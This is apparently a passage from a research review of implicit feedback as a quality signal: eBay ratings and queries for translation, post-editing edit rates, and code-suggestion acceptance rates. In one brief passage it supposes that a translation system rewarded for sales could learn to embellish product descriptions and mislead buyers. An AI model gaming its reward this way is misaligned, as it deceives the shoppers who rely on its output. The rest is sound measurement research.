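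The researchers also trained a second model to predict the stars, so that it could score new translations that no shopper had rated. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with real ratings, compared with 0.87 when the same kind of model was trained to predict simulated ratings. In her thesis, Kreutzer tested the model trained on real ratings with damaged translations. On a scale up to 100, it gave the starting model's translations an average of 53.93. Putting their words in random order lowered the average by only 0.6 points, although BLEU fell to 4.87. Leaving the titles in English raised the score slightly, and empty translations still scored 28.89.

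Training the translation system to increase the ratings this model predicts raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points. Two automatic measures showed no such gain. BLEU barely changed, at 28.41, and translation edit rate, the number of changes needed per 100 words to turn the output into the reference, worsened from 58 to 64.

### The shopper's own words

The second signal came from eBay's search. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English, searched the English listings and translated the titles of the results into Spanish. If the shopper clicked a result, eBay stored the query and the title, each with its translation.

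Kreutzer and colleagues discarded cases in which the query was the same in both languages, or in which the listing contained almost none of the translated query's words. This left 164,065 clicked titles, 15% of the original collection. They scored each translated title by how much of the query it contained:

query recall = query words found in the translated title / words in the query

One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked a title that eBay had translated using "bicicleta" and "cerradura". Both "candado" and "cerradura" can mean "lock", but a "candado" is a padlock and a "cerradura" is usually a door lock. The title contains one of the two query words, so its recall is 0.5. A better translation would have used "candado", which would have raised the recall to 1.

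The researchers rewarded the model for each output word that matched the query, allowing some differences in spelling. This reward alone would have taught the model to output only query words, so they combined it with ordinary training on the logged translations. The table compares this combined method with other ways of training the same starting model.

| Training data | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
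| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Rated titles, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 62.9% |
| Clicked titles, ignoring the queries | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Clicked titles with the query reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |
| 62,162 reference translations | 34.79 | 51.9% |

Training the model only to imitate the logged translations brought BLEU to 34.39. The query reward added 0.13 points, a difference that Kreutzer's thesis reports as not significant. The resulting score was the best of any run without reference translations, and the paper presents this as a success for implicit feedback. Imitation also accounts for about 17 of the 22 points gained in query recall.

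The remaining five points are a real effect of the reward, measured on queries that the model had not seen in training. They show that the model learned to use more of the shoppers' vocabulary, which the reward encouraged. The model trained on reference translations used far fewer of the shoppers' words, so translators and shoppers often chose different ones. BLEU can't show whether using the shoppers' words made the titles better, because it only measures how closely a title matches the translators' wording.

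The paper's examples include an improvement and a new mistake. For a set of makeup brushes, the starting model had written "galletas de maquillaje" (makeup biscuits). The model with the query reward wrote "brochas", the word shoppers had used for brushes. But it translated "foundation", the cosmetic, as "fundación", a charitable foundation, where eBay's existing system had correctly written "base". The error did not affect the reward because "foundation" was not part of the query.

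No expert judged any of this output. The comparison between the two signals is uneven because Kreutzer and colleagues tested the star ratings against human judgments and BLEU, but tested the query signal only against BLEU and its own reward.

There is still good reason to expect more from queries than from stars. A query is a Spanish speaker's short description of the product they want, so it works like a fragment of a reference translation. The shopper writes it before seeing the title or the photograph, so neither can influence the wording. The click confirms only that the listing was relevant enough to open. The researchers did not test how much the clicks contributed, which they could have done by training on titles that shoppers saw but did not click.

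### Sixteen students rate 800 translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) suspected that unreliable ratings had caused the failure at eBay. They collected new ratings under better conditions from the bilingual students whose low agreement was described earlier. One group rated single sentences from TED talks, and the other compared pairs.

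Agreement rose when the researchers kept only the students who rated repeated items consistently. Among the five-point raters, after correction for harsh and generous scoring, it rose from 0.28 for all sixteen to 0.51 for the eight most consistent. In the paired task, it rose from 0.24 for all fourteen students to 0.39 for the five most consistent.

Later papers, such as *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024), cite these results as evidence that five-point ratings of translations are more reliable than comparisons. The 2018 paper calls the two comparable, and the larger gap appears only after the researchers removed half of one group and almost two thirds of the other. Comparisons did well against a different method in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), where annotators who ranked two translations side by side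 agreed with each other more than annotators who marked the errors in single translations.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler also used the students' ratings to train a model that predicts ratings, then used its predictions to improve a translation system. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with five-point ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. It rose only slightly more, to 28.2, with simulated ratings calculated from reference translations.

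The ratings may not be the only cause of this. The rating model also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which made up about 80% of its training examples. The main results don't include a run with these scores alone, or one with the students' ratings shuffled.

If the gain was real, the number of ratings per translation probably explains much of the contrast with eBay. At an agreement of 0.28, the average of sixteen ratings has a reliability of about 0.86, while most eBay titles had one rating. The students also knew both languages and saw no photographs or prices. The researchers had chosen pairs of translations for their clear difference in quality, which made the differences easier to detect. Detailed instructions don't explain the contrast, because the students were only told to choose a rating from "very bad" to "very good".

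### Users who cannot check the original

Later research supports one suspected cause, that people rate translations from languages they don't know well. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. The visitors saw her Spanish messages with English translations, marked each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and chose the picture that matched the message. The researchers had planted errors in two of the four translations.

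Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, such as "write letters" where the message said that she had stepped on them. Those without any Spanish noticed no errors, not even clumsy phrases that other English speakers had spotted in a preliminary check. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish and 36 knew it well, so the differences between groups are less certain than the total number of visitors suggests. But the differences fit the eBay result, since shoppers who need a translation often cannot judge its accuracy.

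Careful readers can notice differences between translations even without the original. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues had 15 avid readers compare published translations of novels with AI versions. The readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. They could not reliably tell which version was human, but they tended to prefer the one they believed was, so their expectations also influenced their preferences. All the automatic measures in the study favoured the AI versions. Although these measures were newer than BLEU, the result is still a reason not to rely on automatic scores alone, as the eBay training tests did.

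These readers were paid, and they read each passage closely before choosing. But pay alone does not make judges agree with experts. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in leading systems' translations, which crowd workers had already rated. Slator's *Google Machine Translation Evaluation* reports that the professionals ranked the systems quite differently and saw a large gap between human and machine translations that the crowd workers had missed.

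Raters can agree with each other without agreeing with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a study of text summaries in which crowd workers agreed with each other slightly better than the experts did in their first round (0.49 against 0.41), yet the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 in a second round, so the 0.12 at eBay may also be a poor guide to how well experts can agree with more preparation.

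Shops can measure what customers buy instead of asking them anything. *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) describes how Alibaba did this with a model trained to stop repeating words, a common fault in machine translation. Experts first rated the translations on a five-point scale. The company then showed the old and new versions to different shoppers. On its Arabic site, the value of goods sold rose by 2.96% with the new model. The experts' ratings and the shoppers' purchases both favoured the new model, but repeated words are an obvious fault, and the result covers only one pair of models.

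Sales are a riskier signal when a system learns from them directly. The translation researcher Rico Sennrich told Slator that he expected better translations to increase engagement, but doubted that optimizing for engagement would produce better translations. A system rewarded for sales could learn to embellish product descriptions and mislead buyers. Shoppers who can't read the original would not notice the embellishments and might give the translation five stars.

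## Corrections made by translators as a measure of translation quality

Many translation agencies have a machine write the first draft and pay a translator to correct it. This post-editing produces an implicit signal from people who, unlike many eBay shoppers, can read both languages. The corrections also seem easy to interpret, since a translator presumably changes what is wrong and leaves the rest. Studies comparing them with direct ratings of the same sentences found correlations between about 0.4 and 0.8. Edits are a better guide to how much work a draft caused than to whether it would have misled a reader, and they vary with the translator.

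### What the edit rate counts

The usual measure is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate. A survey, *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), gives the formula:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected version

An edit inserts, deletes, replaces or moves words. Software looks for the smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the translator's version, and a score of 0 means that the translator changed nothing. The eBay researchers used the same calculation to compare drafts with independent reference translations. This penalizes a good draft for using different words from the reference. HTER mostly avoids this problem because a translator can leave unusual but correct wording unchanged.

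But HTER gives every edit the same weight. Suppose a draft omits the word "not" from a sentence that should have 20 words. Restoring it takes one edit, so HTER is 1/20 = 0.05, although the draft meant the opposite of the original. If a translator makes six stylistic changes to another 20-word sentence whose meaning was right, HTER is 6/20 = 0.30, which is six times worse.

In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018) found drafts that were rated poorly despite few edits and others that were rated well despite many. In one Italian draft, a Romanian sentence about an aircraft without flaps, hinges or ailerons became a sentence about an aircraft without flowers, balconies or lists. The edit rate was only 14%, but linguists rated the draft 28 out of 100. Another draft used masculine word endings for a group of female friends. Its edit rate was 48%, but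 linguists rated it 88 because the meaning was clear.

### Edits compared with direct ratings

HTER's reputation rested largely on a 2006 experiment with one language pair and two translation systems, one known to be good and the other known to be poor. Such a large difference in quality makes a high correlation easier to get. The editors had also practised keeping the edit count low. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with nine language pairs and output from 131 systems in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016).

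The study used 70 or 140 translations for most language pairs and 500 for one. A volunteer corrected each translation with as few changes as possible. Crowd workers separately rated, on a 100-point scale, how well each translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation. The researchers discarded ratings from workers who could not reliably tell translations from deliberately damaged copies, which left an average of 22 ratings per translation.

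The correlation between HTER and the average rating ranged from 0.54 for English to German to 0.78 for German to English. Counting edits against an independent reference translation instead gave correlations from 0.04 to 0.51. The corrections therefore tracked the ratings much more closely than the automatic score did, but were far from interchangeable with them.

Noise in the ratings can explain only a little of the gap. Even if a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, the average of 22 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.90. The edits were probably noisier, since they came from one person per translation.

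Bentivogli and colleagues could measure the benefit of having more editors. Nine professional translators corrected the output of nine neural translation systems on 603 sentences from TED talks. Each translator corrected one draft of every sentence, from a randomly assigned system. Linguists who could see the original sentence rated the same drafts. The table shows how strongly the edits correlated with these ratings, averaged over the systems.

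| Edits needed to match | Dutch to German | Romanian to Italian |
|---|---|---|
| The draft's own corrected version | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| The closest of all nine corrected versions | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| An independent translation | 0.19 | 0.21 |

For about a third of the sentences, the corrected version closest to a system's draft was one that a translator had made from another system's draft. The draft's own editor had therefore changed more than necessary. Using the closest version removes some of the effect of editors' personal preferences, but a translation agency normally pays only one translator to correct a text, so it has no other versions to choose from.

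The correlations are lower than in most of Graham's language pairs, even though the editors were professionals. This is possibly because Graham's editors and raters both worked from a reference translation, so any fault in it could have affected edits and ratings in the same way. Bentivogli's linguists also gave fewer ratings per sentence, which adds noise.

Graham and colleagues then checked whether the choice between edits and ratings would change the result of a competition among 17 programs that predict the quality of a translation without a reference. On the competition's English–Spanish data, HTER and ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The program whose predictions best matched the ratings came only fifth when HTER was the gold standard.

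Both rankings have the same seven programs at the top and the same four at the bottom, though the researchers describe the rankings as considerably different. The rankings disagree mostly about the order of the top seven, where they agree on only 10 of 21 pairs. HTER separated the weak programs from the strong ones but was little help in choosing among the strong ones. *TransQuest* (2020) cites this criticism of HTER and describes a newer competition dataset in which at least three translators rated each sentence.

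### Number of edits, time and perceived effort

The number of edits measures only part of the work of correcting a translation. *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (Koponen, 2012) distinguishes the technical effort of making changes from the time taken and from the cognitive effort of finding errors and working out how to fix them. For example, a wrong word in a tangled sentence may take much longer to find than to replace.

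Koponen studied English news sentences machine-translated into Spanish. Three professional translators had estimated how much editing each translation needed, on a scale from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing). She selected sentences whose estimates were far from the actual edit rate. For 37 sentences, the translators had expected to change at least half of the text, but the edit rate was at most 0.33. For 35 others, they had expected to change at most a quarter, but the edit rate was at least 0.45.

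Sentence length partly explained the disagreements. The 37 sentences that looked worse than they were averaged 40 words and punctuation marks, compared with 19 for sentences with similar edit rates and good estimates. Sentences that needed words moved farther also looked like more work, while changes to word endings seemed easy. Koponen deliberately chose extreme cases, so her results help explain the disagreements but can't show how common they are.

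The difference between how much editing a translation needs and how good it is may not matter to a company that sells corrected translations, because a draft is good for that purpose if it saves time. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, argue that evaluators should judge a translation by its purpose. In their example, "Do not buy this product" in a product review becomes "Do buy this product". The error would be disastrous on a shopping site, but a translator can fix it by adding one word.

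Scarton and colleagues had five professional translators correct 1,047 English–Spanish drafts and recorded how long they took per word. Averaged over the translators, time had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the number of keystrokes, 0.69 with HTER and 0.52 with crowd workers' ratings. The researchers conclude that agencies should prefer measures taken from post-editing.

That advantage is partly due to comparing each translator's edits with the same translator's time, but an agency usually wants to know how long the next translator will need. When the researchers compared each translator's edits with the average time of the other four, the correlations for HTER fell to between 0.45 and 0.62. The correlations for the ratings were between 0.51 and 0.61, and the ratings did better than HTER for two of the five translators. Edits were still a reasonable measure of usefulness, but they were hardly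 better than ratings at predicting other translators' time.

### The same drafts with and without highlights

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a draft is presented changes how much translators edit it. The study involved 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main task, editing machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts. Twelve worked in Italian and twelve in Dutch. In each language, three translators saw plain drafts and three groups of three saw drafts with possible errors highlighted. The table shows how much of the text each group changed.

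| Source of the highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5% | 14% |
| Edits that earlier translators had agreed on | 12% | 10% |
| The translation system's own uncertainty | 13% | 11% |
| A model trained to find errors | 16% | 9% |

With highlights, the Italian translators edited more than twice as much and the Dutch translators edited less. All the groups in each language had the same drafts, so draft quality can't explain the differences. Each group had only three translators, so personal habits may account for some of them. Most of the translators who saw highlights said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing.

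In the plain drafts, the Dutch translators changed almost three times as much as the Italian ones, although Sarti and colleagues consider the machine's quality comparable in the two languages. A company that compared edit rates across languages could therefore spend money improving the wrong system.

Other translators later scored a sample of the results. Editing generally improved the drafts, but the overall scores differed little between the groups. A count of the remaining errors showed a clearer benefit for the Italian translators whose highlights came from earlier edits. Some of the additional edits therefore corrected real errors and others were a matter of taste, and it would be impossible to tell them apart from a log of the edits alone.

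### Sentences left unedited

A draft that the translator leaves unchanged gets a perfect HTER of 0. Graham and colleagues found that such drafts received a wide range of ratings, and they describe two rated 43%. One was an ungrammatical Spanish version of "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought", which the translator should have corrected. The other rendered "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man). The researchers consider this acceptable and blame the low rating on the reference translation, in which the man is sincere. When an unedited sentence has a poor rating, the mistake can therefore be the translator's or the raters'.

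Professional translators miss errors too. In Bentivogli and colleagues' paper, the corrected version of the sentence about the female friends still contains the masculine form "rimasti". Koponen found corrected texts that were missing words or whole clauses from the original.

Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, for example by negating statements or changing numbers. The groups with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors than the group without, so some translators in that group left serious errors in place. A statistical model of the edits also showed that whether a draft was left unchanged depended significantly on the translator.

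A translator may also see a problem but have no time to fix it, or decide that the text is good enough for the client. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality, but they did not set different deadlines, so their result is only weak evidence about work under time pressure.

When translators miss errors, the translation system looks better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious error that takes one edit to fix, and the other 80 are perfect.

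| | Errors corrected | Drafts left unedited | Unedited drafts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful translator | 16 | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Hurried translator | 8 | 92 | 12 (13%) |

If a hurried translator makes half as many edits, the system appears twice as good. A company's edit rate could therefore fall without any improvement in the machine if it pays translators less per text and they respond by checking less. The company can detect this by planting errors and measuring how many the translators catch. Recording whether a translator opened a sentence, and for how long, can at least identify text that nobody checked.

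### From counting edits to marking errors

Neither Graham's study nor Bentivogli's reports how well edits rank whole translation systems by quality. Averaging over many sentences would remove much of the noise, and rotating translators among systems, as Bentivogli and colleagues did, prevents a translator who edits heavily from disadvantaging one system. But HTER would still give trivial and serious errors equal weight.

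Professional evaluators can instead mark each error and its severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which counts most minor errors as one point and major errors as five. Suppose every sentence has 20 words. System A drops "not" from 30 of every 100 sentences and is otherwise perfect, while system B needs one small stylistic change in every sentence.

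| | HTER | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.015 | 30 × 5 / 100 = 1.5 |
| System B | 100 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.050 | 100 × 1 / 100 = 1.0 |

Lower is better in both columns, so A does better on HTER and B does better on MQM. But if major errors counted as three points instead of five, A would score 0.9 and do better on MQM too. Freitag and colleagues chose five because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished the systems. They did not measure how much the errors harm readers.

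The study used translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems, with ten sets for each of two language pairs, including some by humans. Six professional translators marked the errors with the whole document in view, and three of them checked each passage. Other professionals and crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. The published rankings let us count the pairs of sets that each method ranked in the same order as the error marking. Ten sets make 45 pairs, but WMT had not rated one of the Chinese–English sets, so its ratings cover only 36 pairs there.

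| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, simple scores | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, simple scores | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| WMT's original raters | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

Professionals ranked the systems in almost the same order with a simple scale as with detailed error marking, so their experience seems to have mattered more for the ranking than the error marking did. Crowd workers using the simple scale came close to the professionals' ranking for German but did little better than chance for Chinese. They also saw much smaller differences between translations. In German, they gave the best human translation 5.31 and the best machine translation 5.11, while the professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.95.

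Inexperience explains at most part of WMT's disagreement with the professionals. Its English–German raters were researchers and translators, but they provided fewer than one usable rating for every two passages and did not rate the same documents for every system. Experience probably did matter for one human translation that was deliberately written to be less literal. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. A post-editor who also prefers literal wording would make needless changes to such a text, and one who trusts fluent sentences would leave mistranslations in place.

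Even the professionals' two methods agreed much less on single passages, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. The moderate sentence-level correlations between edits and ratings therefore don't prove that edits are a bad measure.

WMT has since come to rely more on experts. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), WMT's direct ratings from 2015 to 2023 came mostly from non-experts. In 2024 it introduced error span annotation (ESA), in which experts mark errors and their severity and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for most languages in 2025. Two language pairs used MQM instead.

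For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation of every system, in which annotators assess several translations of the same text together. To limit the cost, they would see weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on. WMT also decided to count it as an error when a system doesn't follow the instructions supplied with a text, so a system could lose points for an accurate translation in the wrong style.

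These plans still include post-editing. According to WMT, the scores come from error marking, but any reference translations are machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected.

Expert error marking has not produced a single agreed ranking of translation systems either. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that several methods rank systems inconsistently, and it criticizes both ESA and MQM for focusing strongly on accuracy. Edit counts, by contrast, can give accuracy too little weight, because fixing an awkward phrase can take as many edits as fixing a reversed meaning.

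## Accepted code suggestions at GitHub and elsewhere

Programmers can ignore a code suggestion and keep typing, so companies that make code completion tools track how often people accept suggestions. This acceptance rate usually rises when the suggestions improve, and it correlates modestly with how productive programmers feel. However, it is a poor guide to whether the code is correct or the work goes faster, and a company can raise it by showing fewer or shorter suggestions.

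### What the tool records

GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, displays its suggestions in grey at the cursor when the programmer pauses. Pressing a key, usually tab, accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type rejects it. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that Copilot logged. The table gives the average per programmer over four weeks, for 2,047 programmers.

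| Event | Average count |
|---|---|
| Opportunity to suggest something | 13,085 |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 |
| Still there unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Still there unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| Still there, at most slightly edited, after 10 minutes | 382 |

The acceptance rate is 504 / 1,872, or 27%. Retention, which Ziegler and colleagues call persistence, is the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the code after a given time. After ten minutes, 48% were unchanged, and 76% were either unchanged or had edits to less than a third of their text. These edits resemble a translator's corrections, but programmers also change code because their plans have changed.

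Logged key presses don't reliably show whether a programmer found a suggestion useful. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *The RealHumanEval* that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it or put off checking it. A programmer may also reject a suggestion after taking an idea from it.

### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub wanted to know which of these counts best matched users' own sense of productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 replies to usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers into one score and correlated it with the counts from the logs.

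| Measure | Correlation with felt productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Nearly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.22 |
| Accepted characters per opportunity | 0.19 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

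Acceptance rate was the measure most closely related to how productive developers felt, which surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who had expected more from retention. Counting suggestions that survive for ten minutes works almost as well as counting accepted ones if both are divided by the number shown, because how many survive largely depends on how many are accepted. The share of accepted code that survived had practically no relation to felt productivity. The researchers suggest that a useful template to tinker with can be worth more than a perfect but obvious line.

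Even the best correlation, 0.24, is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in the survey scores. Noise in the logs cannot be the main reason for the weakness, because the average programmer saw 1,872 suggestions, enough to measure an acceptance rate of 27% to within about two percentage points.

The study relied on developers' own perceptions of their productivity, and nobody reviewed the code or timed the work. Someone who likes Copilot may accept more suggestions and also rate the tool higher, whatever its effect on their output. Experience may also influence both measures, because junior developers accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains. *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, a later version of the study, checked this by splitting respondents by years of experience. The correlation was positive in all six groups, ranging from 0.14 to 0.27, so experience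 alone doesn't explain it.

According to the later version, neither Copilot's model nor the way it prepared its prompts changed during the four weeks, so the correlation compares people who used the same tool. A company choosing between two versions of the tool needs to know instead whether the version with more acceptances makes the same people more productive. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model, which is plausible but not tested by their data.

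*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found a similar link among 623 researchers who program. The more lines of generated code they said they usually accepted at once, the more productive they felt. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, and it is unknown how much of the accepted code they later rewrote.

### Wrong code that saves work

Programmers may accept incorrect code because fixing it can be quicker than starting from nothing. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, tested this with 49 professional programmers at a large technology company. Five models of different sizes wrote solutions to tasks from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. Each participant saw twelve of these solutions, each beside a correct reference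 solution.

Participants first judged whether the two pieces of code did the same thing, without knowing which one a model had written. They then learned which was which and rated how useful the generated code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix. The researchers excluded three participants for hasty and inaccurate answers, which left ratings of 290 solutions.

Of the 77 solutions that passed their tests, 75 got an average rating of at least "somewhat useful". So did 90 of the 213 that failed, or 42%. In one example, a function for counting even and odd digits failed its tests, but adding a call to take the absolute value fixed it. Usefulness ratings correlated with how little effort participants expected to spend on repairs (0.94), how accurate they thought the code was (0.87), and whether it passed the tests (about 0.62).

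The 42% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues chose many problems on which the largest model's solution failed its tests but closely resembled the reference, or passed despite looking different. Almost-right solutions were therefore overrepresented among the failures.

The participants could also see the correct solution on the screen, which programmers normally can't. A programmer who knows that an absolute value is missing can add it in seconds, but one who doesn't may accept the same code and later spend an hour looking for the fault. The study shows that wrong code can be useful to someone who recognises the error, but not that correctness matters less than effort.

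Beginners often fail to recognise errors. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students in an introductory programming course a completion tool that sometimes made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as `count--` where the program had to count upwards. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the tab key also tended to accept a larger share of the deliberately wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73). The share of all suggestions they accepted had little relation to the number of tests their finished programs passed (correlation −0.10).

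The first correlation is partly a matter of arithmetic. A student who accepts 80% of suggestions without reading them will also accept about 80% of the wrong ones. The correlation shows that a high acceptance rate can come from not reading the suggestions, but it doesn't prove that students with high rates were worse at telling good code from bad. The second figure is too uncertain to interpret alone, because with 55 students the margin of error is about 0.27 either way.

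### Acceptance compared with speed

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues measured acceptance and performance in the same experiment. They assigned 243 people, most of them computer science students, to work with no assistant or with one of seven. Three completed code in the editor and four answered questions in a chat window. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could, and a task counted as solved when the code passed hidden tests. Those without an assistant averaged 400 seconds per task.

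The table covers the three models the researchers tested in both forms. CodeLlama is a family of open models, and the number gives the size in billions of parameters. The last column combines completion and chat.

| Model | Completions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Time per task, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | −64 seconds |
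| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | −78 seconds |

The larger CodeLlama model helped people work faster than the smaller one, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and copied less from its replies. They also rated it the least helpful of the three models, at 3.3 out of 10. Choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have favored the smaller one, even though it saved no time.

Retention, by contrast, fit the differences in speed. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama were more likely to be in the code up to a minute later than those from the smaller CodeLlama. At GitHub, acceptance rate had been a better predictor than retention of how productive people felt. The better signal may therefore depend on whether a company wants to predict satisfaction or speed.

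Three models are too few to settle this. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and GPT-3.5 was the only model that made people faster than having no assistant by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that people worked faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one is somewhat better. In the chat version, they finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

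Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger CodeLlama. In 54% of the comments on it, they said its completions ignored the surrounding code or used the wrong programming language, compared with 32% for the smaller model. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the smaller CodeLlama and GPT-3.5. Such problems can lower acceptance without much harming the finished work.

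Benchmark scores predicted users' speed better than acceptance rates did, but only roughly. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher on HumanEval than the chat version of the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster, and the margin of error included no difference. GPT-4o, a stronger model that the researchers tested only in chat, did not save users significantly more time. The tasks were short, which may have left little time to save.

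### Feeling faster and being faster

In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers thought that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) cites the difference as a perceived productivity gain of 20% against an actual loss of 20%.

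Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The gap is still a problem for the GitHub study, because a signal chosen because it matches how productive developers feel can be wrong in the same way their feelings are. Ziegler and colleagues mention an earlier, smaller example, in which 25 people who tried Copilot and an older completion tool liked Copilot but did not finish measurably faster with it.

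Other measurements found large time savings. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the most repeated figure comes from an exercise in which GitHub's researchers had 95 developers build a small web server. Those with Copilot finished 55% faster. A tool trained on public code is well suited to building a standard program from scratch, while experienced maintainers already know their projects well and have less to gain from suggestions. Neither result shows whether the developers who accepted the most suggestions gained the most.

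Measures of speed and test results also miss faults that appear later. De Moor and colleagues cite studies of code repositories in which duplicated and quickly rewritten code became more common as AI assistance spread. They also cite a large survey in which AI use was associated with 5% more software delivery but 10% more instability. These are correlations, and other changes in the industry may have contributed. But a log that tracks a suggestion for ten minutes would miss such problems even if the suggestion had caused them. Experienced reviewers could look for these problems and would be the closest counterpart to the trained judges in search and the professional translators. None of the studies of acceptance described here had such reviewers assess the accepted code.

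### Differences between programmers, projects and languages

Acceptance also varies for reasons unrelated to the model. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 21.2% of Copilot's suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Most of this difference came from differences between users. People who mainly coded at weekends accepted a larger share, while those who normally worked on weekdays accepted slightly less on the rare weekends when they coded.

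*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. It compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features and kept those that differed by a statistically significant and reasonably large amount. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted many before, and to projects where acceptance was already common. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code and the time it took to generate made no notable difference.

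The editor version did matter, with developers on older versions accepting more suggestions. The company could not disclose which model had produced each suggestion but confirmed that newer editor versions generally came with newer models. It believes the models had become less suited to the code its developers were writing. If so, this part of the variation in acceptance may reflect a real fall in quality.

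Jiang and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from twelve features, none of which described the suggestion. It was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Acceptance therefore seems to depend on the developer and the project rather than the suggested code.

Data from Copilot contradict the strongest version of that conclusion. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built a similar predictor from 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it scored the accepted one higher about 80% of the time. This fell to 63% without information about the suggestions, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor used a detailed numerical representation of the code and Copilot's own confidence, so it could detect differences that length and similarity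 miss.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing when the suggestion appears. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers reviewed recordings of their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of a model predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. A programmer can reject a good suggestion because it appears while they are thinking about something else.

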